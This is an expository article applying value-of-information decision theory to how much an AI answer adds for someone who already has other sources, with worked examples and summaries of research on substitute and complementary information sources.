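# The marginal value of an AI answer to someone who has other sources of information

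## How the value of an answer is measured

The marginal value of an AI answer is how much it improves a decision compared with what the person would have decided using other sources, such as a search engine, a colleague, a reference book or another model. The idea comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, which measures the value of information by its effect on decisions. A tourist who asks a chatbot for a museum's opening hours, instead of finding them on the museum's website, saves perhaps a minute. A patient who learns from a chatbot that two of her medicines interact badly, when her doctor had missed it, may gain much more, even though the two answers are equally accurate.

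The question applies most directly to systems that only give information. Software that sends emails or moves money acts on the world itself, but a system that only answers has its effects through people who read the answer and then act differently from how they would have acted. A large share of AI use is of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million conversations and put 49% of them under "asking", defined as seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. Another 40% requested some output, such as a draft or a piece of code, and the rest expressed views or feelings. The figures cover only consumer accounts and stop in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The paper says that one of the largest topics, factual queries about people, events, products and recipes,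 appears to be a very close substitute for web search. It did not measure this, but if it is right, a great many of those users could have asked elsewhere.

### A decision problem and its parts

To measure what an answer changes, one must first specify the decision problem of the recipient, the person or organisation that receives the answer and makes the decision. The problem has four parts. The state is the fact that the recipient does not know and that matters to the outcome. The prior is the probability the recipient gives to each possible state before learning anything more. The actions are the options the recipient can choose from, and the payoff is a number for each combination of action and state. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. The state is rain or no rain, and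 the actions are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. The payoff is −100 for getting caught in the rain without it, −50 for carrying it on a dry day, and 0 for the other two combinations.

A householder's boiler has failed because of a fault in either the pump or the valve. The two are equally likely, and there is time to order only one replacement part. Ordering the right part has a payoff of 100, and ordering the wrong one has a payoff of 0. Without more information, the expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) is 50 whichever part the householder orders.

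A signal is any observation whose content depends, even loosely, on the state. Suppose a web search points to the faulty part 80% of the time, whichever part it is. Out of 100 such householders, 50 have a broken pump, and the search points to the pump for 40 of them. The other 50 have a broken valve, and the search wrongly points to the pump for 10 of them. The search therefore points to the pump for 50 householders, 40 of whom have a broken pump, so a householder who gets this result should raise the probability of a broken pump from 50% to 80%. This revised probability is the posterior, and the rule for calculating it is Bayes' rule. Acting on it gives an expected payoff of 80, and by symmetry the same is true when the search points to the valve.

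The value of the information is the expected payoff with the signal minus the expected payoff without it. For any signal S:

v(S) = (expected payoff when the recipient picks the best action after seeing S) − (expected payoff of the best action picked without S)

The search result is worth 80 − 50 = 30. If an AI answer is right 90% of the time, it is worth 90 − 50 = 40. Both figures are standalone values, meaning the expected gain to a recipient who has no other source. A source that was never wrong would be worth 50, the most any source could be worth to this householder.

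This method dates back at least to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), a book on how much evidence a manager should gather before acting. It defines the expected value of perfect information (the 50 above) and the expected value of sample information (the 30 and the 40), then subtracts the cost of obtaining the information to get a net gain. If each source charged the householder 35, the AI answer would still be worth buying, for a net gain of 5, but the search would not. Raiffa and Schlaifer did not claim to be the first to use these formulas. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the same subtraction to a company bidding for a construction contract. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance is its expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

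### Answers that cannot change the action

Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that a signal's value comes entirely from the outcomes that change the decision. For each possible outcome, they calculate how much better off the decision maker would be for having changed the original choice in response, and then average the results. If the householder would have ordered the pump without the AI answer, then half the time the answer also points to the pump, the order stays the same, and the gain is 0. The other half of the time the answer points to the valve, and switching raises the expected payoff from 10 to 90, a gain of 80. The average gain is 40, as before.

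Counting households gives the same result. Among 100 householders who would have ordered the pump, the AI answer corrects the choice of 45 whose valve was broken and misleads 5 whose pump really was at fault. The remaining 50 end up with the part they would have ordered anyway. The value of 40 is an average over all 100, calculated before anyone knows which group they are in, so it can be positive even though the answer harms five of them.

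An answer that could not have changed the action therefore has no value in this sense, even if it is true and new. Suppose a plumber has listened to the boiler and is 95% sure that the pump has failed. She consults the same AI system, and it points to the valve. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the pump falls to about 68%, but she still orders the pump. She would also have ordered it if the system had pointed to the pump. The answer is therefore worth nothing to her, even when the valve really is broken and the answer is both correct and new to her. In this two-part problem, a signal that is right with probability q is worth 100 × (q − p) to someone who already gives the more likely part a probability of p, and nothing if p is at least q.

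The value of an answer depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. In the umbrella problem of Guo and colleagues, getting wet is twice as bad as carrying the umbrella for no reason, so a sensible person leaves it at home only when the chance of rain is below one in three. Suppose that the chance of rain is 50% and that a forecast is right 60% of the time. A dry forecast lowers the chance of rain only to 40%, so the person carries the umbrella whatever the forecast, and the forecast is worth nothing even though it is informative. If the forecast were right 80% of the time, the person would leave the umbrella at home after a dry forecast, and the forecast would be worth 10. For the householder with the broken boiler, a signal with only 60% accuracy would be worth 10.

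In some decisions the action is to state a probability, so every shift of belief matters. A forecaster paid for the accuracy of her percentages, for example, will change them after almost any evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the penalty for error is logarithmic, as statisticians often make it for such forecasts, the value of a signal equals its mutual information with the state, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. On that measure the search result carries about 0.28 bits and the AI answer about 0.53, so the answer is worth nearly twice as much as the search, whereas to the householder it was worth only a third more. Neither ratio is correct in general, because the value of an answer depends on the decision it informs. A claim that one source is twice as good as another is therefore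 incomplete unless it specifies what the recipient has to decide.

### The assumption of good use

In this framework the value of a signal is never negative, because a recipient can always ignore the signal and do what he would have done without it. Amin and colleagues make the same point with a definition based on losses avoided, whereas the one above uses payoffs gained. This is guaranteed only for an ideal recipient, who knows how reliable the source is and draws the right conclusion from the signal. A physician who trusts an AI diagnosis more than its record warrants, and sets aside her own observations, can do worse with it than without it. For real people, then, v(S) is an upper bound on the benefit of a signal and does not limit the harm it can do.

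The guarantee also assumes that other people do not act differently because someone has become better informed. *Information Value Theory* takes the competing bids as given, but if the other companies learned that one bidder knew their figures, they might all bid differently, and that bidder could end up with less profit than before. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that extra information can leave a player worse off in a game, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. Generically, every game allows this unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. The boiler example meets the guarantee's condition, since a boiler does not react to what its owner has looked up. Most advice about matters of fact meets it too, but advice on a negotiation or an auction does not.

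### Value to the recipient and value to society

The payoffs in all these sums are the recipient's, and they need not be money. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, the director of a clinic must choose between an old drug and a new one, and counts patients cured. The payoffs need not be morally good either. If the householder choosing between two parts were instead a burglar choosing between two houses, one of them empty tonight, an AI answer that picked out the empty house 90% of the time would be worth 40 to the burglar, by the same arithmetic. To the owner of the house, its value would be well below zero. A high value therefore doesn't make an answer morally good, and when the recipient's plan is harmful, other people have reason to worry about the answer because it is valuable to the recipient.

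The private and social value of information can differ even when nobody intends harm. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, imagined a community of similar people who trade in perfect markets without knowing which of several future states will come about. Someone who learned the answer alone could profit by trading on it. Hirshleifer then asked how much the whole community should pay an outsider to inform everybody at once, and answered "NONE", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009). These people can only exchange what they already have, so knowing the future doesn't give them more of it, and once everybody knows, nobody can trade at a price that doesn't reflect the news. The result depends on people being limited to exchange. If every householder with a broken boiler receives a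 better answer, more boilers work, and the private gains add up to a public one. A share tip is closer to Hirshleifer's case, since a chatbot that gave the same tip to every investor at once would enrich hardly any of them.

### The proposal

So far every recipient has had a single source, but most real recipients have several. Amin and colleagues take rising scores on fixed benchmarks as evidence that the standalone value of AI answers is rising, but they argue that an assistant should be judged by v(A|H), the value of the answer A to someone who already has the information H. The proposal to be tested is that this quantity also measures the answer's influence, so that an answer can change a person's decisions, for good or ill, only as far as it improves on that person's other sources. If the proposal is right, a would-be poisoner with a good library gains little from a chatbot, and a voter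 who reads several newspapers has little to fear from a slanted chatbot. The claim about the poisoner depends on what the library contains and whether he would have found it there. The theory has to account for more in the voter's case, because a slanted adviser chooses what to say. A signal with a fixed 90% accuracy cannot represent the adviser's leverage, meaning how far that choice can change the recipient's decision given the recipient's other sources.

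## The value an answer adds to what the recipient already knows

A householder who has already searched the web has less to gain from the AI answer than one who has nothing else to go on. Amin and colleagues calculate v(A|H), the marginal value of the answer, as the value of A and H together minus the value of H alone:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Both terms on the right assume an ideal recipient.

Suppose the search and the AI system make mistakes independently. If both indicate the pump, the odds that the pump is at fault are 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the AI indicates the pump and the search indicates the valve, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the pump, or about 69%. In either case the householder should order the part the AI names, and she will be right 90% of the time. The two sources together are therefore worth 40. The search alone is worth 30, so the AI answer adds 10. For a householder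 who asked the AI first, the search adds 40 − 40 = 0, because it changes how confident she is but never what she orders.

The credit each source gets therefore depends on which one comes first. If the search comes first, it gets 30 of the 40 and the AI gets 10. If the AI comes first, it gets all 40 and the search gets nothing. Neither split is more correct. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) define both what the human adds to the AI and what the AI adds to the human. To divide credit among many signals, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a signal adds to every possible combination of the others. For the boiler, this gives the AI 25 and the search 15. The average is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a householder who has already searched should pay at most 10 for the AI answer, because that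 is all it would add to what she knows.

The marginal value also has a ceiling. No answer can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 50 to the householder, so an answer can add at most 50 − 30 = 20 to her search. For the plumber who was 95% sure of the pump, the ceiling is 5. But the ceiling also depends on the payoffs, so it can be high even for someone who is nearly certain, if a mistake would lose a lot. If the right part were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the plumber's ceiling would be 500.

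### What a benchmark score says about marginal value

Developers usually test a model on its own, which gives evidence about the standalone value of its answer, v(A). The answer's marginal value to someone who already has information H is v(A|H). Amin and colleagues prove that v(A) does not limit the ratio v(A|H)/v(A), which can be any number from zero upwards.

The ratio of an answer's marginal value to its standalone value can be below one when the recipient sometimes already has the AI's exact answer and otherwise has nothing. If a friend has already forwarded the same answer in three cases out of four, the marginal value is a quarter of the standalone value. The overlap is milder when an AI reads the same X-ray as the radiologist it advises.

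The ratio can exceed one only if the recipient already knows something that helps her interpret the answer. Suppose the AI says only that "the left-hand part" has failed, and that it is correct 90% of the time. The pump is on the left in 60% of boilers and on the right in the rest. Someone who doesn't know the layout can do no better than assume that the pump is on the left. She will order the correct part 58% of the time, so the answer is worth 8. The layout alone is worth nothing, because it doesn't indicate which part has failed. But a householder who can see the layout will order the correct part 90% of the time, so the answer is worth 40 to her, five times its standalone value. As the two layouts approach equal frequency, the standalone value falls towards zero and the ratio grows without limit.

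A higher benchmark score can leave the marginal value unchanged, as Amin and colleagues point out, because the model may have become better at things the recipient already knew. But the score still helps set a lower bound. An ideal recipient can always ignore H and follow the AI, so v(A|H) can't be less than v(A) − v(H). In the original boiler example this bound is 40 − 30 = 10, which is exactly what the AI adds. If a model clearly outperforms a person on the task she faces, with the same payoffs, it must have something to add. When the model is no better than she is, the bound is zero or below, and the marginal value could lie anywhere between zero and what she would gain from perfect information. To narrow the range, an evaluator needs the person's results on the same cases and a record of where she and the model disagreed.

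### Marginal value in bits

For the forecaster whose penalty for error is logarithmic, the marginal value of A is the conditional mutual information between A and the state, which is how much someone who already knows H learns about the state from A. The search alone provides 0.28 bits and the AI answer alone provides 0.53. Together they provide 0.64, so the AI adds 0.36 bits to the search, and the search adds about 0.1 bits to the AI. The search is therefore still valuable to the forecaster after she has consulted the AI, because it moves her probability from 90% to either 97% or 69%, whereas it was worth nothing to the householder.

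One argument for treating the figure in bits as the standard one comes from *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014). The paper starts from the same difference between best attainable results, which it traces to 1962 work by the statistician Morris DeGroot. It adds the condition that merging possible states the signal cannot help tell apart must not raise the signal's value. The paper shows that with three or more states, only conditional mutual information meets this condition, apart from a choice of units. With two states, many other measures also meet it, including the householder's payoff.

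Ordinary decisions with more than two states often break the condition. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the fault is in the pump, a 30% chance that it is in the valve and a 30% chance that it is in the thermostat, and that an answer reliably reveals only whether it is the pump. Without the answer, the householder orders the pump and has an expected payoff of 40. With it, she orders the pump if that is the fault and otherwise guesses between the other two, which raises her expected payoff to 70, so the answer is worth 30. If the shop sells the valve and thermostat only as a single unit, she orders that unit without the answer and has an expected payoff of 60. The answer raises this to 100, so it is worth 40. The answer carries 0.97 bits in both cases. The theorem supports using bits to compare information when nobody knows what it will be used for, but this householder does know, and the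 answer is worth more to her when the valve and thermostat are sold together.

### Overlap

Amin and colleagues relate marginal value to what two sources have in common by supposing that a person and an AI system both draw on one large stock of evidence. For example, a surveyor might have to estimate the cost of repairing an old house. Each piece of evidence, such as a crack, a damp reading or the price of a similar job, indicates the true cost with an independent random error. The penalty is the square of the error in her estimate, so the value of information is the amount by which it reduces the variance of the cost given what she knows. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, is easier to work with because the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up.

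Before anyone looks at the house, the variance is 1, so the prior precision is also 1. The surveyor and the AI each have 40 pieces of evidence, with a precision of 0.1 apiece. On its own, the AI's answer raises the precision to 5 and lowers the variance to 0.2, so its standalone value is 0.8. The surveyor's own evidence also leaves her with a variance of 0.2, so even a perfect answer could add at most 0.2 to what she knows.

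How much of that 0.2 the AI supplies depends on the overlap coefficient λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the surveyor already has. Amin and colleagues split the AI's estimate into a part that follows from hers and an independent remainder. With τ₀ for the prior precision, and τ_H and τ_A for the precision of the human's and the AI's evidence, the precision of the remainder is

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

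and the marginal value of the answer is

v(A|H) = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_new)

At an overlap of 0.5, the surveyor and the AI share 20 pieces of evidence. The answer adds 0.25/0.1875, or about 1.33, to her precision, so its marginal value is 1/5 − 1/6.33, or about 0.042. That is about a twentieth of its standalone value of 0.8.

The AI has 20 pieces of evidence that the surveyor lacks, with a combined precision of 2, but its conclusion adds only 1.33 to her precision. The rest is lost because the conclusion averages old and new evidence, and she can't separate them exactly. Subtracting her own overall estimate doesn't fully solve this, because that estimate averages all 40 of her pieces and the AI used only 20 of them. If the answer lists its evidence, she can add the 20 new pieces to her own. Her total precision is then 7, and the answer is worth 1/5 − 1/7, or about 0.057, roughly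 a third more than the conclusion alone. Amin and colleagues calculate only the value of a conclusion, but the figures for listed evidence follow from the same model.

| Overlap | Value of the conclusion alone | Value when the answer lists its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The list makes no difference when there is no overlap. At an overlap of 0.9 it nearly doubles the value of the answer, though the value is small with or without it. The calculation assumes that the surveyor can recognise which pieces are new and interpret them as well as the AI did.

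Amin and colleagues also show that, for an ideal recipient, marginal value rises with the AI's precision and falls with overlap and the recipient's own expertise. With no overlap, the same AI estimate is worth 0.33 to a novice whose own evidence has a precision of 1, 0.089 to the surveyor, and 0.029 to an expert whose evidence has a precision of 9.

In this model, an AI can also have a better benchmark score but contribute less. For example, one AI has 40 pieces of evidence, all new to the surveyor, while a stronger one has 60, of which she already knows 36. The stronger AI has the higher standalone value, 0.86 against 0.80, but its conclusion adds only 0.059 to her knowledge, against 0.089 for the weaker one.

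Whether newer models tend to be like the second AI depends on how overlap changes as models improve. Amin and colleagues expect it to stay about the same, because they assume that a model draws its evidence at random from everything AI can access in a field. If there are 10,000 accessible pieces of evidence and a professional knows 3,000 of them, a model that uses 1,000 will share about 300 with her, and one that uses 5,000 will share about 1,500. The overlap is about 30% in both cases. On this account, overlap depends on the field, and progress raises only the AI's precision. Better models would then add more in every field, but the gain would be smaller where people already know most of what a model can learn.

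Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if the accessible stock of evidence grows, for instance when models gain new sensors or can take in new kinds of data, or if people change which evidence they attend to. Random drawing is also a strong assumption. If a model learns a field's commonly repeated facts before the obscure ones, its early versions will overlap heavily with what professionals know, and later versions will overlap less. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real fields to future work, so the expectation of stability comes from a theoretical model of evidence and no data support it yet.

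### Estimating marginal value from records

Nobody can write down everything a person knows, so any estimate of v(A|H) needs an observable proxy for H. Guo and colleagues use the person's decisions, reasoning that any information she uses must eventually show up in how her decisions vary from case to case. Their measure, agent-complementary information value, is the best payoff attainable using both her decisions and the AI's answers, minus the best payoff attainable using her decisions alone.

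The calculation needs past cases that record the person's decision, the AI's answer and the true state. The analyst fits one statistical model that predicts the state from the decision and the answer, and another that predicts it from the decision alone. For each case, the analyst uses each model's probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected payoff, then scores that action against the true state. The estimate is the average score with the first model minus the average score with the second. In 1,000 past boiler repairs, the actions picked with the first model would match the AI's answers and be right about 900 times. Those picked with the second would match the choices householders made after a web search and be right about 800 times. The estimate would be 10, which is the correct value.

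When a person's decisions stand in for their knowledge, information they had but did not use counts as information they lacked. If a radiologist saw a shadow on an X-ray but did not use it in her decision, an AI that reports the shadow gets credit for adding it. The estimate also depends on the fitted models. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on one kind of error, the payoff lost because the models' probabilities are miscalibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance do not happen 70% of the time. In a check on chest X-rays, three standard fitting methods gave fairly different estimates of the image's value to someone with no other source: 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

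Their main medical example also uses chest X-rays. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, as shown by two blood tests, and the human decisions come from radiologists' reports at a Boston teaching hospital. Guo and colleagues trained five image models and tested them on 12,229 images. Each model captured at least 20% of the total available value that the radiologists' decisions had left unused, and the reports also added value to each model. One model outperformed the others at every probability threshold at which a doctor might switch actions, which suggests that its lead does not depend on the payoffs. The 20% figure is less certain, because a rule-based program reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain. Much of what the radiologists knew may have been lost at that step, and the AI models would then get credit for supplying it.

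### What people gained in practice

The estimate gives what an ideal reasoner could gain, which Guo and colleagues name as a limitation in the 2024 paper. Their work on deepfakes shows how far people can fall short of that ideal. They reanalysed an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. People's first judgements contained about 15% of the total possible value, and the AI's predictions about 65%. An ideal reasoner who saw the predictions would therefore have reached at least 65%, but people's judgements after seeing them contained about 30%.

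The reanalysis also showed that knowing whether a face in the video flickered would have improved people's judgements more than it would have improved the AI's predictions. This suggests that the AI was already using that clue and people were not. Seeing the AI's prediction only slightly changed how much the clue would have helped people.

Guo and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether their measure could identify the more helpful of two AI models. They recruited 421 people in the United States to guess the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with a bonus for accuracy. Each participant saw 12 houses, described by six features, and guessed every price alone before revising the guesses with help from an AI. The experimenters made two of the features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, hard to interpret by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and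 altering their scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to keep it from being too accurate. The other used only the four that participants could understand. A standalone benchmark would have rated the two AIs about equal, since their average errors were 14.30% and 14.51%, but the estimated marginal value, in squared dollars of error, was 6.5 × 10⁸ for the first and 3.7 × 10⁸ for the second.

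Participants cut their errors by 6.24 percentage points with the first AI and by 5.96 with the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, and the paper's main text presents it as support for the measure. But the appendix reports a p-value of 0.555, so the difference could easily be chance. Among participants who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, the second AI, which had the lower marginal value, did slightly better, cutting errors by 6.33 points against 5.96. It was also ahead by a similar margin when participants saw a standard explanation, which listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted price.

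Although the first AI always had more to offer, it helped participants more than the second only when the screen also highlighted the features from which it drew information that people tended to lack. With the highlights, participants cut their errors by 6.94 points using the first AI and by 5.31 using the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.001). This result fits the example of the surveyor, who gained more from an answer that separated new evidence from old. However, the experimenters had built the task to contain information people couldn't use.

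Guo and colleagues say that the marginal value of AI advice predicts how much people improve with it. An older data set gives a rougher test of this claim across four tasks: recognising art, sarcasm, cities and census facts. Among art, sarcasm and census facts, the tasks with higher estimated marginal value also showed more improvement. But cities had the lowest estimated marginal value of the four and more than twice the improvement seen for census facts. In every task, people gained far less than the estimated marginal value, from about an eighth of it for census facts to just over a third for cities.

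Amin and colleagues show that for squared error, logarithmic loss and related penalties, the improvement a person actually gets equals v(A|H) minus a shortfall, which is the average distance between her decisions and the ideal ones. If she counts shared evidence twice, for example, the shortfall can exceed v(A|H), making the improvement negative.

### When the answer changes what the recipient looks up

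Even an ideal reasoner can end up making worse decisions if the answer affects H. v(A|H) compares decisions with and without the answer while holding H fixed. But people often ask an AI first and then decide how much further to look, so the answer can affect H. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses this sequence for a recipient who reasons perfectly but has to spend resources to get any further information.

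In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a payoff of 3 if the illness is severe (10% probability), 1 if it is mild (30%), and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Not treating has a payoff of 0. Without an AI, the doctor benefits from ordering tests. Her treatment decisions then have an average payoff of 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting the tests' cost of 0.244.

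Now an AI tells her, without error, whether the illness is severe, and she treats the severe cases. Each remaining patient is twice as likely to be harmed by treatment as to have the mild illness, and further tests are no longer worth their cost to her, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The average payoff of her decisions falls by about 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is better off because she keeps the whole 0.300 and spends nothing on tests, but the patients as a group are worse off because those whose mild illness the tests would have caught now go untreated. If she had kept ordering the same tests, the AI's answer could not have lowered the quality of her decisions.

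Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, as with the householder choosing between a pump and a valve. With three or more states it can, depending on the payoffs and the cost of further information. In the deepfake and house-price studies, people gave their own judgements before seeing the AI's prediction, so the estimates apply to people who have already done their own thinking. Someone who asks the AI first may never gather the information those people had.

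## When other sources make an answer worth less, and when they make it worth more

Each source a recipient consults can leave less for the next one to add. In the boiler example, the AI answer is worth 40 to a householder with no other source and only 10 to one who has already searched the web. This pattern does not hold in the same example when the sources are equally accurate.

Suppose the householder can look at several websites, each of which is right about the faulty part 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first website is worth 30. The second adds nothing, because she still orders the right part 80% of the time. If it agrees with the first, she orders the part she would have ordered anyway. If it disagrees, the two parts are equally likely again, so she does no better by switching.

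A third website adds 9.6 on average. The first two agree 68% of the time. When they agree, she is about 94% confident, and a third that disagrees only lowers her confidence to 80%, so she keeps the same order. When they disagree, which happens the other 32% of the time, she is at 50% and the third website is worth 30 to her, as much as the first was, so the average gain is 0.32 × 30 = 9.6. A fourth website adds nothing, and a fifth adds 4.6.

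The second website is worthless to her even though it does not repeat the first. A forecaster with the logarithmic penalty would get 0.18 bits from it, on top of the 0.28 bits from the first. So an evaluator who finds that people with one source gain nothing from a second can't conclude that the second is redundant or that a third would be useless. The householder could make the same mistake if each website charged 3, because the second would look like a waste of money. But if she buys it, and pays for a third only when the first two disagree, she spends about 4 on average and gains 9.6.

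Two sources are substitutes if each is worth less once the recipient has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The relation is always mutual, because having H changes the value of A by v(A,H) − v(A) − v(H), and having A changes the value of H by the same amount. For the first two websites the change is 30 − 30 − 30 = −30, so they are substitutes. But for a householder who has already seen one website, the next two are complements, because either alone adds nothing and together they add 9.6.

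### Sources that are worth more together

In the clearest case of complements, each source is useless until the recipient combines it with the other. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives an example that amounts to guessing whether two fair coins match. Someone who sees one coin still has an even chance of guessing right, while someone who sees both knows the answer. If a right guess has a payoff of 100, each coin is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 50. The answer "the left-hand part" is like one of the coins if exactly half of all boilers have the pump on the left. A person who combines answers from several AI models can benefit in the same way.

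Sources that are somewhat useful alone are often worth more in combination. Chen and Waggoner mention a commuter who wants to know whether it will rain. She learns a little from the dew point or the temperature alone, but rain is likely when the two are close, so each reading makes the other more useful. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are more like substitutes, since each is probably worth less to her once she has the other.

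Sources can also be complements when neither helps to interpret the other. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, and their errors are independent. Out of a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The AI flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a patient it flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The doctor and the AI both flag 490 of the sick patients but only about 100 of the healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance.

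If treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good, treatment makes sense only when the chance of illness is above 50%. Neither flag alone is then enough to justify treatment, so each is worth nothing by itself. Together they lead the doctor to treat 490 sick patients and 100 healthy ones, a net gain of 390 if each right treatment counts as 1. The AI's flag has value in this example only because the doctor also has a source of her own.

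The same two flags become substitutes if the treatment is mild enough. Suppose treating a sick patient does 99 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 1%. One flag is then enough to justify treatment. If the harm of one needless treatment counts as 1, a single source is worth about 59,300 per million patients, and the other source adds only about 10,900, mainly by flagging sick patients the first one missed.

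Both calculations assume that the sources' errors are independent. If the same harmless shadow on an X-ray misleads both the doctor and the AI, a second flag barely raises the chance of illness. But even two sources with independent errors are never complements when their value is measured in bits, because the recipient can partly predict the second from the first, and knowing the first does not make the second any less noisy. The doctor's two flags are complements only because she must choose whether to treat, and one flag is not enough evidence for her to do so. In the surveyor's problem, where every piece of evidence moves the estimate a little, the AI's answer is always worth less to someone with more evidence of her own.

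A safe option can also turn the householder's two websites from substitutes into complements. Suppose the shop offers to send both parts, for a payoff of 85 whichever one has failed. Without any information, she accepts. Following one website would make her right only 80% of the time, so she still accepts, and that website alone is worth nothing. With two websites, she orders a single part when they agree and both parts when they disagree, which raises her expected payoff to 91.2. The second website is therefore worth 6.2 to someone who has seen the first, but nothing to someone who hasn't.

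### Relations that hold in every decision

Some pairs of sources might still be substitutes or complements no matter what the recipient has to decide. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) uses these terms only for such pairs. Its example of substitutes is a pair of advisers who work from the same sources and always say the same thing. One of its examples of complements is an enemy's encrypted messages and the code that deciphers them.

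In many cases of complements, one source gives no information about the state by itself. That source is worth nothing alone in any decision, and its value alongside another source can't be below zero, so the two must be complements. The boiler's layout is worthless alone, so it and the answer "the left-hand part" are complements in this strong sense.

When both sources are informative by themselves, the conditions for them to be complements are stricter. Börgers and colleagues work these out for two possible states and two sources that can each give one of two messages. The sources are complements in every decision only if at least one pair of messages, each of which makes a state more likely by itself, leaves that state no more likely than before when the recipient receives both. In their example, two analysts watch a technology company. One learns whether the lead engineer is leaving to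 start a competitor, and the other learns whether the engineer's project is likely to succeed. Whether each report is good or bad news depends on the other. A promising project is good news if the engineer stays and bad news if the engineer leaves. A doubtful project is bad news if the engineer stays, because the company will keep spending money on it, and good news if the engineer leaves.

For two sources to be substitutes, their agreement must add nothing. When both point to the pump, the recipient must be exactly as confident as the stronger of the two alone would have made her, and the same must hold for the valve.

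The two websites meet neither condition, so whether they are substitutes or complements depends on the decision, as it did when the shop offered to send both parts. They cannot be substitutes in every decision, because her confidence rises from 80% to 94% when they agree. They also cannot be complements in every decision, because their agreement never lowers her confidence in the part they name. The same is true of any two sources that make independent mistakes and can be wrong in either direction.

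Börgers and colleagues also show that, in this simple setting, almost any small change in the probabilities stops two sources from being substitutes in every decision, while complements can remain complements after such a change. Substitutes are therefore rare across the range of possible probabilities, unlike complements, but this does not measure how often people meet either kind of pair. Two advisers who read the same newspaper are fairly common, and if one occasionally misremembers an article, they no longer meet the definition exactly but are still substitutes in most decisions people face.

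Some natural examples of complements can become substitutes when one detail changes. A weather forecast is more useful to someone who knows how good the forecaster is, and the forecaster's qualifications alone normally don't help predict tomorrow's weather. But suppose that better qualified forecasters tend to work in rainier places. Good qualifications are then weak evidence of rain, so they have a small value to someone who is almost undecided about taking an umbrella. Once she has a strong forecast, though, they may no longer be able to change her choice, in which case the two sources are substitutes for that decision.

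### Relations within a single decision

Because few pairs qualify under the strict definition, Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements for a given decision and prior. They also distinguish a whole source from its parts, which matters when an AI answer contains several pieces of information.

Their example can be put as a quiz with two yes-or-no questions and two hints. Either hint alone gives the answer to question 1. Each hint also contains one of two clues to question 2, and like the two coins, the clues settle it only together. If question 1 pays 120 and question 2 pays 100, one hint is worth 60, because it replaces the contestant's guess at question 1 with the right answer. A second hint adds 50 by settling question 2, so the hints are substitutes. If question 1 pays 100 and question 2 pays 120, the first hint is worth 50 and the second adds 60, so the hints are complements.

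In both versions the overall figure combines opposite effects. A hint becomes less valuable to the contestant if she overhears only the answer to question 1, but if she overhears only one of the clues, the hint that contains the other clue becomes more valuable. Chen and Waggoner call two sources weak substitutes if each loses value when the recipient gets all of the other. Moderate substitutes must also lose value when she gets any part of the other, and strong substitutes must do so even when noise is added to that part. The two hints are at best weak substitutes. Many AI answers are probably mixed in the same way. A recipe that repeats the steps in a cookbook and also explains why the sauce keeps separating is partly a substitute for the book and partly a complement to it.

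Chen and Waggoner asked whether any sources, apart from trivial cases, are substitutes in every decision, and whether someone who is free to design the decision can always make a given set of sources substitutes. Their answer to both questions is mostly no, though they had more success with complements.

The distinction also affects how well people can choose sources on a fixed budget. Chen and Waggoner show that when the available sources are weak substitutes, an efficient method can guarantee at least 63% of the best possible result. When the sources are complements, no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of that result, because a valuable combination may consist of sources that look worthless until all of them are combined.

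Whether pieces of information are substitutes or complements also affects when people share them. In a prediction market, traders earn money by improving the market's forecast. If their information is strongly substitutable, they rush to reveal it before someone else makes it worthless. They wait if it is strongly complementary, because it will be worth more after the others have revealed theirs.

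### The point at which the decision changes

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) examines which starting beliefs make two sources substitutes for a recipient who chooses among a fixed number of actions. Its main result is that the first source can lower the value of the second only if some message from the first would change the recipient's best action.

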